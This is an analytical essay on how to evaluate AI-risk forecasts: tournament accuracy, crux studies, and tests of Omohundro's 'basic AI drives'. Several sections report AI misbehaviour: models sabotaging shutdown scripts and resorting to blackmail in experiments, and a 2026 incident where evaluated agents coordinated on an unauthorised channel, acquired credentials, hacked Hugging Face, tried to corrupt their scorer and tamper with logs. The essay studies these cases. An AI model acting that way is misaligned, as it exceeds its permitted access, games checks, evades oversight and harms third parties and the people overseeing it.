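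Skill may also fail to carry over to a different type of question on the same subject. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions. In tests about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that such systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) than on standard ones. People may not have the same weakness, but many estimates of AI risk are conditional, and few forecasters have a record on such questions.

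### The tournament and its estimates

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 172 questions. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). (Hadshar's summary swaps these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI-risk questions, which is more than the 80 it lists.) Over four stages, participants discussed the questions in teams and revised their own forecasts, and they could win prizes for good written reasoning. For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts (reciprocal scoring).

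Two of the questions asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster of a given size. Hadshar reports these median answers.

| What AI would cause | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: more than 10% of humans die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: no humans left, or fewer than 5,000 | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
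| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Experts and superforecasters disagree most, in relative terms, about the nearest date. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to about 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. But humanity's survival to 2030 would be even weaker evidence about which group is right than its survival to 2100.

### Who had been accurate by mid-2025

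The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results for the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring at about the participants' 3rd percentile.

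Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical forecaster to the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat extending the trend.

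It is hard to judge extinction estimates by short-run scores. The no-change rule did at least as well as the typical individual, and it gives a 0% forecast for extinction. That forecast is not reassuring, because the rule contains no information about AI. A person who habitually expects little to happen can also score well on questions like these, and would give a low extinction estimate however large the real danger.

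Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened, and the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
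| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This helps explain why the two groups were equally accurate overall.

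### No link between accuracy and estimates of risk

The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants with better short-run accuracy did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks.

The institute's summary gives no confidence intervals for these correlations, but they can be estimated roughly from the sample size. A correlation of zero among 117 people, the number of superforecasters and AI experts behind the extinction medians, would have a 95% interval of about −0.18 to 0.18. With all 169 participants, the interval would be about −0.15 to 0.15. Even a correlation of 0.18 would mean that accuracy accounted for only about 3% of the variation in risk estimates. The tournament results therefore make a strong link between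 accuracy and risk estimates unlikely, but they don't rule out a weak one.

Short-run skill may still carry over to long-run questions, but only long-run outcomes could test whether it does. If good and poor short-run forecasters give similar estimates of risk, a reader who considers only the good ones will find much the same disagreement as among all the forecasters.

### The Olympiad result and extinction

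It might seem possible to get round this by looking only at AI. The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. By Bayes' rule, someone who had been undecided about which group's forecast to believe should now favour the experts by

8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7 to 1.

The tempting next step is to apply these odds to extinction. An undecided reader would have averaged 3% and 0.38% to get about 1.7%. Weighting the experts 3.7 to 1 gives

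(3.7 × 3% + 1 × 0.38%) / 4.7 ≈ 2.4%.

Multiplying the ratios for all four AI outcomes gives odds of about 65 to 1, which would move the reader's estimate almost all the way to the experts' 3%.

Multiplying the ratios is a mistake because the outcomes were not independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who underestimated that would have been wrong on all four for the same reason. If any one of the outcomes had made the other three nearly certain, the combined ratio would be much closer to that of a single question, between about 2 and 4.

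Even the 3.7 doesn't carry over to extinction, because it compares two forecasts about mathematics. Applying it to extinction assumes that the group that forecast mathematics better also judges the danger better. An extinction estimate depends on how soon very capable AI arrives and on how likely such AI is to kill nearly everyone. The Olympiad result is evidence about the speed of progress. Someone who thinks advanced AI would be deadly and someone who thinks it would be harmless could both have given the medal an 8.6% chance, in which case the medal isn't evidence for either view over the other.

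The survey after the tournament, in which participants forecast extinction again on the assumption of AGI by 2070, makes it possible to separate the two parts of the disagreement roughly. If AI could cause extinction only after AGI had arrived by 2070, the medians of those who answered, with and without that assumption, would imply the following:

| | Chance of AGI by 2070 | Chance of extinction given AGI | Chance of extinction |
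|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 22.5% | 1% | 0.225% |

The groups would then differ by a factor of about 1.5 on whether AGI arrives in time and by a factor of 6 on the risk if it does. Medians don't necessarily multiply like this, and fewer than 25 experts answered, so the figures are only a guide. Still, a superforecaster who took the Olympiad result as proof that AGI will arrive by 2070 should move from about 0.2% to about 1%, and would need a further argument about the danger to move to 3%.

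The answer also depends on the definition. The survey had a separate question about "transformative AI", defined as AI in a world where annual economic output exceeds 115% of its previous peak. Assuming this happens by 2070, the experts' median risk estimate was 3%, three times the superforecasters' 1%. Disagreement about the pace of change may therefore explain a good part of the original gap, but it doesn't explain all of it under either definition. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk look for near-term questions whose answers would change their long-run estimates, which is a more direct approach than relying on benchmark scores.

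### How much the null result can bear

The near-zero correlations are also limited because most of the subjects covered by the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and combining them may have hidden real links. For example, people who gave low risk estimates might have done better on questions about unlikely events, because the events didn't happen, while people who gave high estimates did better on questions about AI, because progress was fast. These tendencies could cancel out, making accuracy appear unrelated to risk estimates even though the two were related on both kinds of question.

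Calculating a correlation for the AI questions alone would avoid the cancellation, but the four outcomes in the table moved together and amount to little more than one test. Anyone who expected rapid progress would do well on it. If those people also gave higher risk estimates, as the medians for the two groups suggest, the correlation would be positive. It would have the same weakness as the Olympiad inference, because correctly predicting fast progress doesn't show that someone is right about how dangerous AI will be.

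The participants' accuracy also probably varied less than the general population's, because the organisers had recruited people with proven forecasting records or specialist knowledge. A narrower range makes correlations smaller. If accuracy and risk estimates had a correlation of 0.3 in a broad population, the expected correlation in a sample whose accuracy varied half as much would be about 0.16, roughly the smallest this tournament could have distinguished from zero. A score based on 38 questions is also partly luck, which would shrink the correlation further.

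*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers capable of subjective experience, gives some independent support for the null result, though it measured a different skill. It compared participants' beliefs with how well they predicted the answers of others in their own field. Of about 50 correlations, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The organisers caution that people may do well at this task because they can guess who else is taking part, which needn't make their own views more accurate.

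The tournament's resolved questions also covered less than three years. More will resolve in 2030, when the institute plans to check whether forecasters who were more accurate over five to eight years hold different views on risk. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91) if he doesn't. Either result will again be evidence mainly about the pace of progress.

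### Political forecasts 25 years on

A better test would compare the accuracy of the same people's short-range and long-range forecasts. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It uses forecasts from 1988 and 1997, in which specialists and well-educated generalists estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and successful secessions. By 2022 all these forecasts could be scored.

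| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the event happened within 25 years | 5 of 42 (12%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in Brier score per extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Lower scores are better. The specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the generalists, and over 10 and 25 years they easily beat a forecast based on how often such events actually happened. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists, so they weren't just raising the alarm more often. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over generalists.

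Accuracy fell over longer forecast periods for both nuclear weapons and borders, and it fell two and a half times as fast for borders. Part of the decline occurred because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes everyone's Brier score worse when the events are uncommon. Someone who knew the overall 25-year frequency in advance and forecast it for every country would score about 0.10 on nuclear weapons and 0.17 on borders. Accuracy therefore fell faster for borders partly because borders changed more often.

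The nuclear result is encouraging because it shows that knowledge can still improve forecasts 25 years ahead, but it is fragile. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, and AI has not been changing slowly. They also compared specialists with generalists, which is different from selecting the individuals with the best short-run scores.

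The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which is the part of the study most like an extinction question. The averages were as follows:

| Nuclear weapons used in combat within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better score so far because they gave lower forecasts, which always score better when an event doesn't happen, and nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists' Brier score for these forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. For 2047 and 2097 the two groups give almost the same answer, so which group is more skilled makes little difference to the long-run estimate. Good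 and poor forecasters in the 2022 tournament also held similar views of the long run.

People's general outlook was more closely related to these forecasts. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile expected war more often, and the correlation strengthened from 0.55 for the 10-year forecasts to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.77 as the horizon lengthened to 100 years. With 34 people, part of that rise could be chance. The pattern fits a complaint in *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* that the 2022 tournament's long-range forecasts read more like opinion polls than predictions. If that complaint is right, a forecaster's good record on next year's events may reveal very little about the opinion behind a forecast for 2100.

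### Newer forecasts from the expert panel

*Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's current three-year survey of a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The outcomes of the forecasts in its June 2026 results are not yet known, but the forecasts already show a change from 2022. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster gives an even chance that by 2028 AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert's date is 2030, and the public's is 2037.

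In 2022 it was the superforecasters who expected slower progress in AI. This contrast shows that it would be risky to apply the Olympiad odds to today's experts and superforecasters as if each group's outlook were fixed. It doesn't show that individuals changed their minds, because the two panels contain different people and the questions differ. The later panel also forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. These forecasts are so close that the outcome probably won't help much in deciding which group to trust.

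## Testing the observable consequences of a risk argument

A track record is evidence about a forecaster, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster's argument about AI is sound. Reviewers can sometimes test the argument separately, because it may have implications for machines that could exist long before any catastrophe. One example is the argument that capable machines will resist attempts to switch them off.

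### Finding the checkable part

Armstrong and Sotala start with the argument's conclusion and look for an observation that someone who believed it would expect and someone who rejected it would not. They then examine the argument's assumptions, including unstated ones, to find where the two people disagree.

For example, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that humans can never understand what it is like to be a bat. Armstrong and Sotala derive the prediction that if someone made a bat intelligent enough to talk to, the conversation about its experiences would eventually reach an impasse. Nobody can run this test yet, but a conversation that never reached an impasse would count against Nagel's argument.

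Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) extracted three predictions from the intuitions behind John Searle's Chinese Room argument in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The first is that philosophical work on the gap between symbols and meaning may help people design better AI. The second is that the symbol-manipulating programs of Searle's day would not succeed. The third is that a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does. They judged the first two correct and thought it was too early to assess the third.

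The success of neural networks does little to show that Searle was right, because he denied that a computer simulating a brain would understand anything. A generous grader might still call the third correct too, because neural networks loosely resemble brains.

Working out an argument's observable consequences can also show that it rules out very little. Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This limits AI less than it seems to, because it still allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

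Armstrong and Sotala warn against listing assumptions until the prediction becomes a hundred pages of special cases. They would stop when most parties agree that the listed assumptions are the real sources of disagreement. A reviewer who keeps adding assumptions after that may unintentionally weaken the argument.

The observation must also be one that the argument's opponents did not expect. If supporters gave it a 90% chance and opponents gave it 80%, seeing it raises the odds in the supporters' favor by a factor of only 9/8.

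### Omohundro's chess robot

This method is well suited to an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that harmless goals can produce harmful behaviour. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

In a March 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being switched off is a very bad outcome by the robot's own standards, because it could play no more games, so it will act to prevent that. It will also try to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, which would help with almost any goal, with no particular concern for whom it hurts. Omohundro also expected it to break into other machines and copy itself.

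It is easy to distort this claim when turning it into a prediction.

| Part of the claim | What Omohundro said | An easy distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Goal-seeking systems that are "sufficiently powerful" | Every chatbot |
| Exceptions | Systems whose designers counteract the drives | None |
| Behaviour | Resisting being turned off, acquiring resources | Killing everyone |
| How often | In "almost every" such system | In some system, some day |

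The first three distortions make the claim too strong, and the last makes it too weak. A fair version might be that, unless its designers have trained it not to, a system will usually try to avoid being switched off if it pursues a goal, can work out that being switched off would prevent it from succeeding, and has some way to avoid it.

Omohundro gave no date and no test for whether a system is "sufficiently powerful", so a defender of his argument could dismiss any obedient machine as not powerful enough. To prevent this, testers need to measure the system's power separately, for example by checking beforehand whether it can predict the effect of a shutdown and carry out the steps needed to avoid one.

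Omohundro's later summary, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), makes a weaker claim than he made in 2008. It concludes that a machine whose goal is good chess "should" try to avoid being turned off, meaning that this would serve its goal. The 2008 claim was that machines will try to avoid being turned off, which also requires them to pursue their goals consistently and to notice that avoiding shutdown would help.

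### The 2014 verdict

Armstrong and colleagues divided the claim in two. The weak claim is that AIs of ordinary design could develop these drives, and the strong claim is that they very likely would. They called the weak claim "nearly certainly true", because each step in Omohundro's story helps the AI achieve its goal. For the strong claim they found four hidden assumptions:

- Superintelligent AIs would have different motives from a good many humans, or humans who became superintelligent would develop the drives too.
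- The advantages of being hard to exploit outweigh the disadvantages of becoming a strict maximiser.
- AIs that maximise something are similar enough for general statements about them to hold.
- The drives would be so strong that an AI would sacrifice everything else to its goals.

The second assumption concerns Omohundro's argument, drawn from economics, that AIs will remove inconsistencies from their preferences and end up acting to maximise a utility function. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. Without this consistency, a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy.

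Armstrong and colleagues replied that no real machine can calculate the expected utility of every action, and that an AI might refuse to become a strict maximiser because it could lose some of its values. Humans are inconsistent too, but other people rarely exploit them repeatedly. Groups of agents might also agree not to become strict maximisers so they can get along.

Their evidence against the first assumption was that many people neither maximise anything nor try to become more rational, and some turn down powerful careers. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 5*, a forum version of the analysis, objected that rationality is a means to an end in Omohundro's argument, so someone who gives up some of it for pleasure is no more a counterexample than someone who spends their savings on a trip to Tahiti. This objection answers the examples of people who trade clear thinking for pleasure,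 but it is less convincing for people who simply don't pursue power, because power would help with most of their goals too.

Armstrong and colleagues also counted critics' failure to refute the claim as evidence for it. Whenever someone proposed an easy way to remove the danger, those who had warned of it found a flaw. This is weak evidence, because the people finding the flaws were defending their own argument. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad has since challenged the appeal to instrumental convergence in such arguments.

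The 2014 verdict is reasonable, but "nearly certainly true" means little because almost no observation could refute the claim that an AI could develop these drives. One clear case would confirm it. The strong claim is the one that matters for risk, and testing it means counting how often capable systems behave this way.

### Evidence from experiments and from Hugging Face

By 2025 researchers could test parts of the claim on language models. In experiments by Palisade Research, some models solving maths problems sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. In experiments by Anthropic, models from several companies resorted to blackmail in a fictional office when they learned that they were about to be replaced. Critics objected that the instructions were ambiguous or that the scenarios encouraged the behaviour, and the rates of sabotage and blackmail changed a lot with the wording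 of the prompts. These results support the weak claim, but they are poor evidence for "almost every" because the experimenters designed the situations to provoke the behaviour.

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out digital tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing their ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, in an evaluation called ExploitGym, and was not running an experiment on these drives. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that the agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

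Many of the agents believed their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to make the automated scorer accept a false solution. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that agents also tried to tamper with logs.

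The incident matches some of Omohundro's predictions better than others.

| Prediction | What happened in 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The system acquires resources | Agents obtained internet access, credentials and access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers | Good |
| It breaks into other machines | Agents hacked Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability | Partial |
| It resists being switched off | After OpenAI took their message channel offline, agents built another; some agents accepted their own failure to help the rest | Unclear |
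| It protects its measure of success from corruption | Agents tried to corrupt the scorer | Poor, unless a high score was itself the goal |

The last prediction comes from the paper's abstract, which Omohundro (2007) had put online before the conference. In the talk he described a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the number without playing chess, but doing so is useless if its goal is to win actual games. The agents at OpenAI behaved more like the robot with the first goal, although the scorer belonged to OpenAI and was not part of the agents.

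Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent whose self-sacrifice is hard to classify. It wrote "We should obey collective", delayed, and then apparently agreed to try an experiment that would make it fail individually. A simple reading of "AIs will be self-protective" predicts the opposite. But Omohundro's chess robot protects itself only because nobody else will play its chess. If an agent wants its group to succeed and hundreds of others are still working towards that goal, the same reasoning can favour sacrifice. A reviewer who accepts this explanation has to admit that self-protection would also have counted as a success for the theory.

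### Three ways to code the incident

A reviewer could classify the HuggingFace hack as confirmation. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls it "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had considered possible. He is right if the prediction was that AI systems will break rules and take resources to reach a goal in ways nobody intended.

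Omohundro's specific claim is better coded as partially supported. The agents acquired resources as a means to an end, as he predicted, but the evidence on whether they resisted shutdown is ambiguous. His condition that nobody has counteracted the drives is also hard to check, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test but the models had been through a lot of other training. The task itself called for hacking, so the attack is less surprising than it would have been from a chess robot.

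A third reviewer might instead classify the incident as a failure by OpenAI, which set impossible tasks, used a scorer that agents could fool and failed to contain the agents. On this view, the incident is mainly evidence of badly designed tests and weak security, which engineers could fix without settling whether AIs in general seek power.

These codes don't exclude each other, because they answer different questions. The 700 agents out of 1,200 (58%) aren't independent confirmations of the theory, because the agents were reading each other's messages. One agent issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board in the periods when it was active. For a test of "almost every system", the whole incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200, and people are studying it because it went wrong.

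The evidence about motive is also limited, which is why "apparent motive" is the right phrase. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for METR's investigation. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms and limited the inquiry to one week of a two-month episode. There was far too much material to read by hand, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

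A fuller investigation could help reviewers choose between the codes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. If training had rewarded cheating, the third code would look stronger. Similar behaviour in systems with very different training would favour Omohundro's argument.

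### Barnett's argument about human values

Observations can also count against a warning. In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on the forum Less Wrong that the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, were evidence against part of the earlier case for worry. His argument comes down to four steps:

1. Earlier warnings treated it as a major difficulty to specify what people value in a form that a machine could use.
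2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can, at least in ordinary cases.
3. Developers can use judgements like these to specify what an AI should aim for.
4. This part of the problem has therefore turned out easier than expected, and the people who gave the warnings should be somewhat less pessimistic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others rejected the first step. They said they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and had doubted only that it would care about them. Barnett had anticipated this reply. He wrote that his point was about whether people could get a usable specification, and that he wasn't accusing them of predicting that AIs would fail to understand human values.

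Reviewers can check this step by reading what people wrote at the time. In 2014, for example, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that human morality is "likely very complicated to encode in a computer". They took this as a reason to expect AIs to have relatively simple goals, which supported Omohundro's strong claim. So part of the earlier case did depend on the difficulty of specifying values, though this passage can't show what Yudkowsky believed.

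The second step is fairly safe for ordinary cases. The third is the weakest, because a judge that does well on ordinary cases may do badly when a capable system is searching for cases the judge gets wrong. The agents at OpenAI spent days looking for such weaknesses in their scorer. A language model can also accept a bad excuse even if it represents human values accurately. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the AI analysis in the investigation was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. "It was very credulous," he told The Indian Express.

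The fourth step follows in a modest form, because if specifying human values was one of several obstacles and has become easier, the total risk should fall by some amount. But Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on the robot misunderstanding anyone. A chess robot could know that its owner wants to switch it off and still resist, because its goal is chess. Barnett's evidence is much more relevant to what goals developers can give an AI than to what an AI with the wrong goal would do.

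### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The 2025 essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" makes a broader complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Mechanize, which published the essay, has a commercial interest in the dispute because Barnett co-founded the company to automate work with AI.

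The complaint assumes that confidence in a theory should come from predictions that could have failed. A defender can correctly reply that the book's main claim could fail, since it would be wrong if someone built superintelligence with current methods and people survived. But that test would come too late to be useful, so the complaint is better understood as being about evidence available beforehand.

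The next premise is that the book offers little such evidence and relies heavily on parables and an analogy with human evolution. Defenders can point to intermediate predictions like Omohundro's, which people made well before today's systems existed. This is a good defense of the general idea that AIs will pursue goals in unwanted ways, but a much weaker defense of the claim that everyone will die, because many people who expect AIs to behave this way don't expect them to kill everyone.

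The last premise is that believers count bad behaviour by AI as support but dismiss good behaviour, since a dangerous AI might also behave well until it was powerful enough not to. Here simple arithmetic shows how much of this asymmetry is legitimate. Suppose that a model would pass a certain safety test 90% of the time if the warnings were right and 95% of the time if they were wrong. Someone who starts with a 10% belief in the warnings should move as follows:

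| Test result | How much likelier if the warnings are right | New belief |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 10% / 5% = 2 times | 18.2% |
| Pass | 90% / 95% ≈ 0.95 times | 9.5% |

A failed test should raise the estimate of risk much more than a passed test lowers it. But a pass must still lower it a little, and many independent passes would lower it a lot. The essay is right to object to anyone who raises their estimate after each failure but leaves it unchanged after each pass. However, a person's mistake in weighing the evidence wouldn't show that the warning itself is untestable. A fair way to settle the charge is to ask people who believe the warning, in advance, what would make them less worried and by how much.

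### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute put this question to 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, chosen because they disagreed strongly (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants, all of whom were experts in relevant fields. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

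Over eight weeks, sceptics and participants concerned about AI risk read, argued and forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 in which annual world output stayed below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic 80. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public as the reason, rather than the discussion.

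Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive doesn't seem to explain it either. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

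The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk. They proposed questions about possible events, and most of these questions would resolve by 2030. They then forecast how likely each event was and what they would believe about the risk if it did or didn't happen.

### What a crux is worth

A crux is most useful when its answer is uncertain and would change someone's mind a lot. Suppose a person puts the risk at 10% and sees a 20% chance of a warning signal by 2030 that would raise their estimate to 26%. Without the signal, their estimate has to fall to 6%, because

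0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%.

On average, the answer will move the estimate by

0.2 × (26 − 10) + 0.8 × (10 − 6) = 3.2 + 3.2 = 6.4 percentage points.

Rosenberg and colleagues measured the value of information of each crux question by comparing it with an oracle that tells the person whether AI will cause the catastrophe. For at least half of the participants in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

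| | Risk at the start | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

These figures fit a measure based on entropy, a standard way to express uncertainty as a number. On that measure, learning the answer would remove about 5% of the concerned participant's uncertainty and about 9% of the sceptic's. The invented crux above would also remove about 9%, but it scores much higher when judged by average shift. It would shift that person's estimate by 6.4 points on average and an oracle would shift it by 18, which makes the crux 36% as good as an oracle. A percentage for the quality of a crux is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

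A question can inform both sides without narrowing their disagreement. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1%, gives the same warning signal only a 2% chance, and would move to 10.8% if it appeared and 0.8% if it didn't. The gap between the two people is now 9 points, and would be 15.2 points with the signal and 5.2 without it. If the true chance of the signal is 20%, the average gap afterwards will be 7.2 points, and if it is 2%, the average will be 5.4. But if both people had given the signal a 20% chance and were right, the average gap would still be 9 points, because neither would expect to move in any particular direction. A crux can normally be expected to narrow a gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely the event is.

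### How little the cruxes explained

The best crux the participants found for narrowing the gap was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. For the typical pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic on this measure, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Halving the gap would take about 13 questions that good if they were independent, but the real questions, like the tournament's questions on AI progress, are not.

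The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

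These results partly answer the charge that the risk argument is unfalsifiable. The concerned participants named events that would reassure them, including a failure, year after year, to find the dangerous capabilities. But the effect was small, and the 22 participants may be more open to evidence than most people, since they had agreed to spend weeks looking for such events.

Rosenberg and colleagues expect most of the questions to resolve in 2030, so the main test is still to come. The METR question could resolve before its deadline, but only as "yes". The Hugging Face incident is close to the real-world demonstration that the sceptics asked for in place of a theoretical argument, but it shouldn't count as a "yes" by itself. METR's August report was about agents that cheated, coordinated and hacked, which is different from finding that AI can replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. The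 incident may still have changed some participants' estimates, and asking the same 22 people again would be an easy way to find out.

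## Judging forecasts by consistency, agreement and reasoning

Most of the crux questions will stay open until 2030, but reviewers can already check whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent with each other, whether one skilled group can predict another's answer, how well a forecaster does on questions with known answers, and how they argue for their numbers.

### Numbers that have to fit together

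A consistency check needs at least two answers from the same person to questions that the rules of probability connect. Extinction by 2050 implies extinction by 2100, so the earlier date can't get the higher probability. Extinction caused by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. Conditional forecasts are tied together by

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction if no AGI).

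Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, a 20% chance of extinction if it arrives and a 1% chance if it doesn't. These answers imply an overall risk of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%. If the same expert puts the overall risk at 5%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

The check has to use individual answers, because group medians can break the rules even when every member obeys them. Imagine three people who divide the risk of extinction between AI and everything else:

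| | AI | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Person B | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Person C | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 11% |

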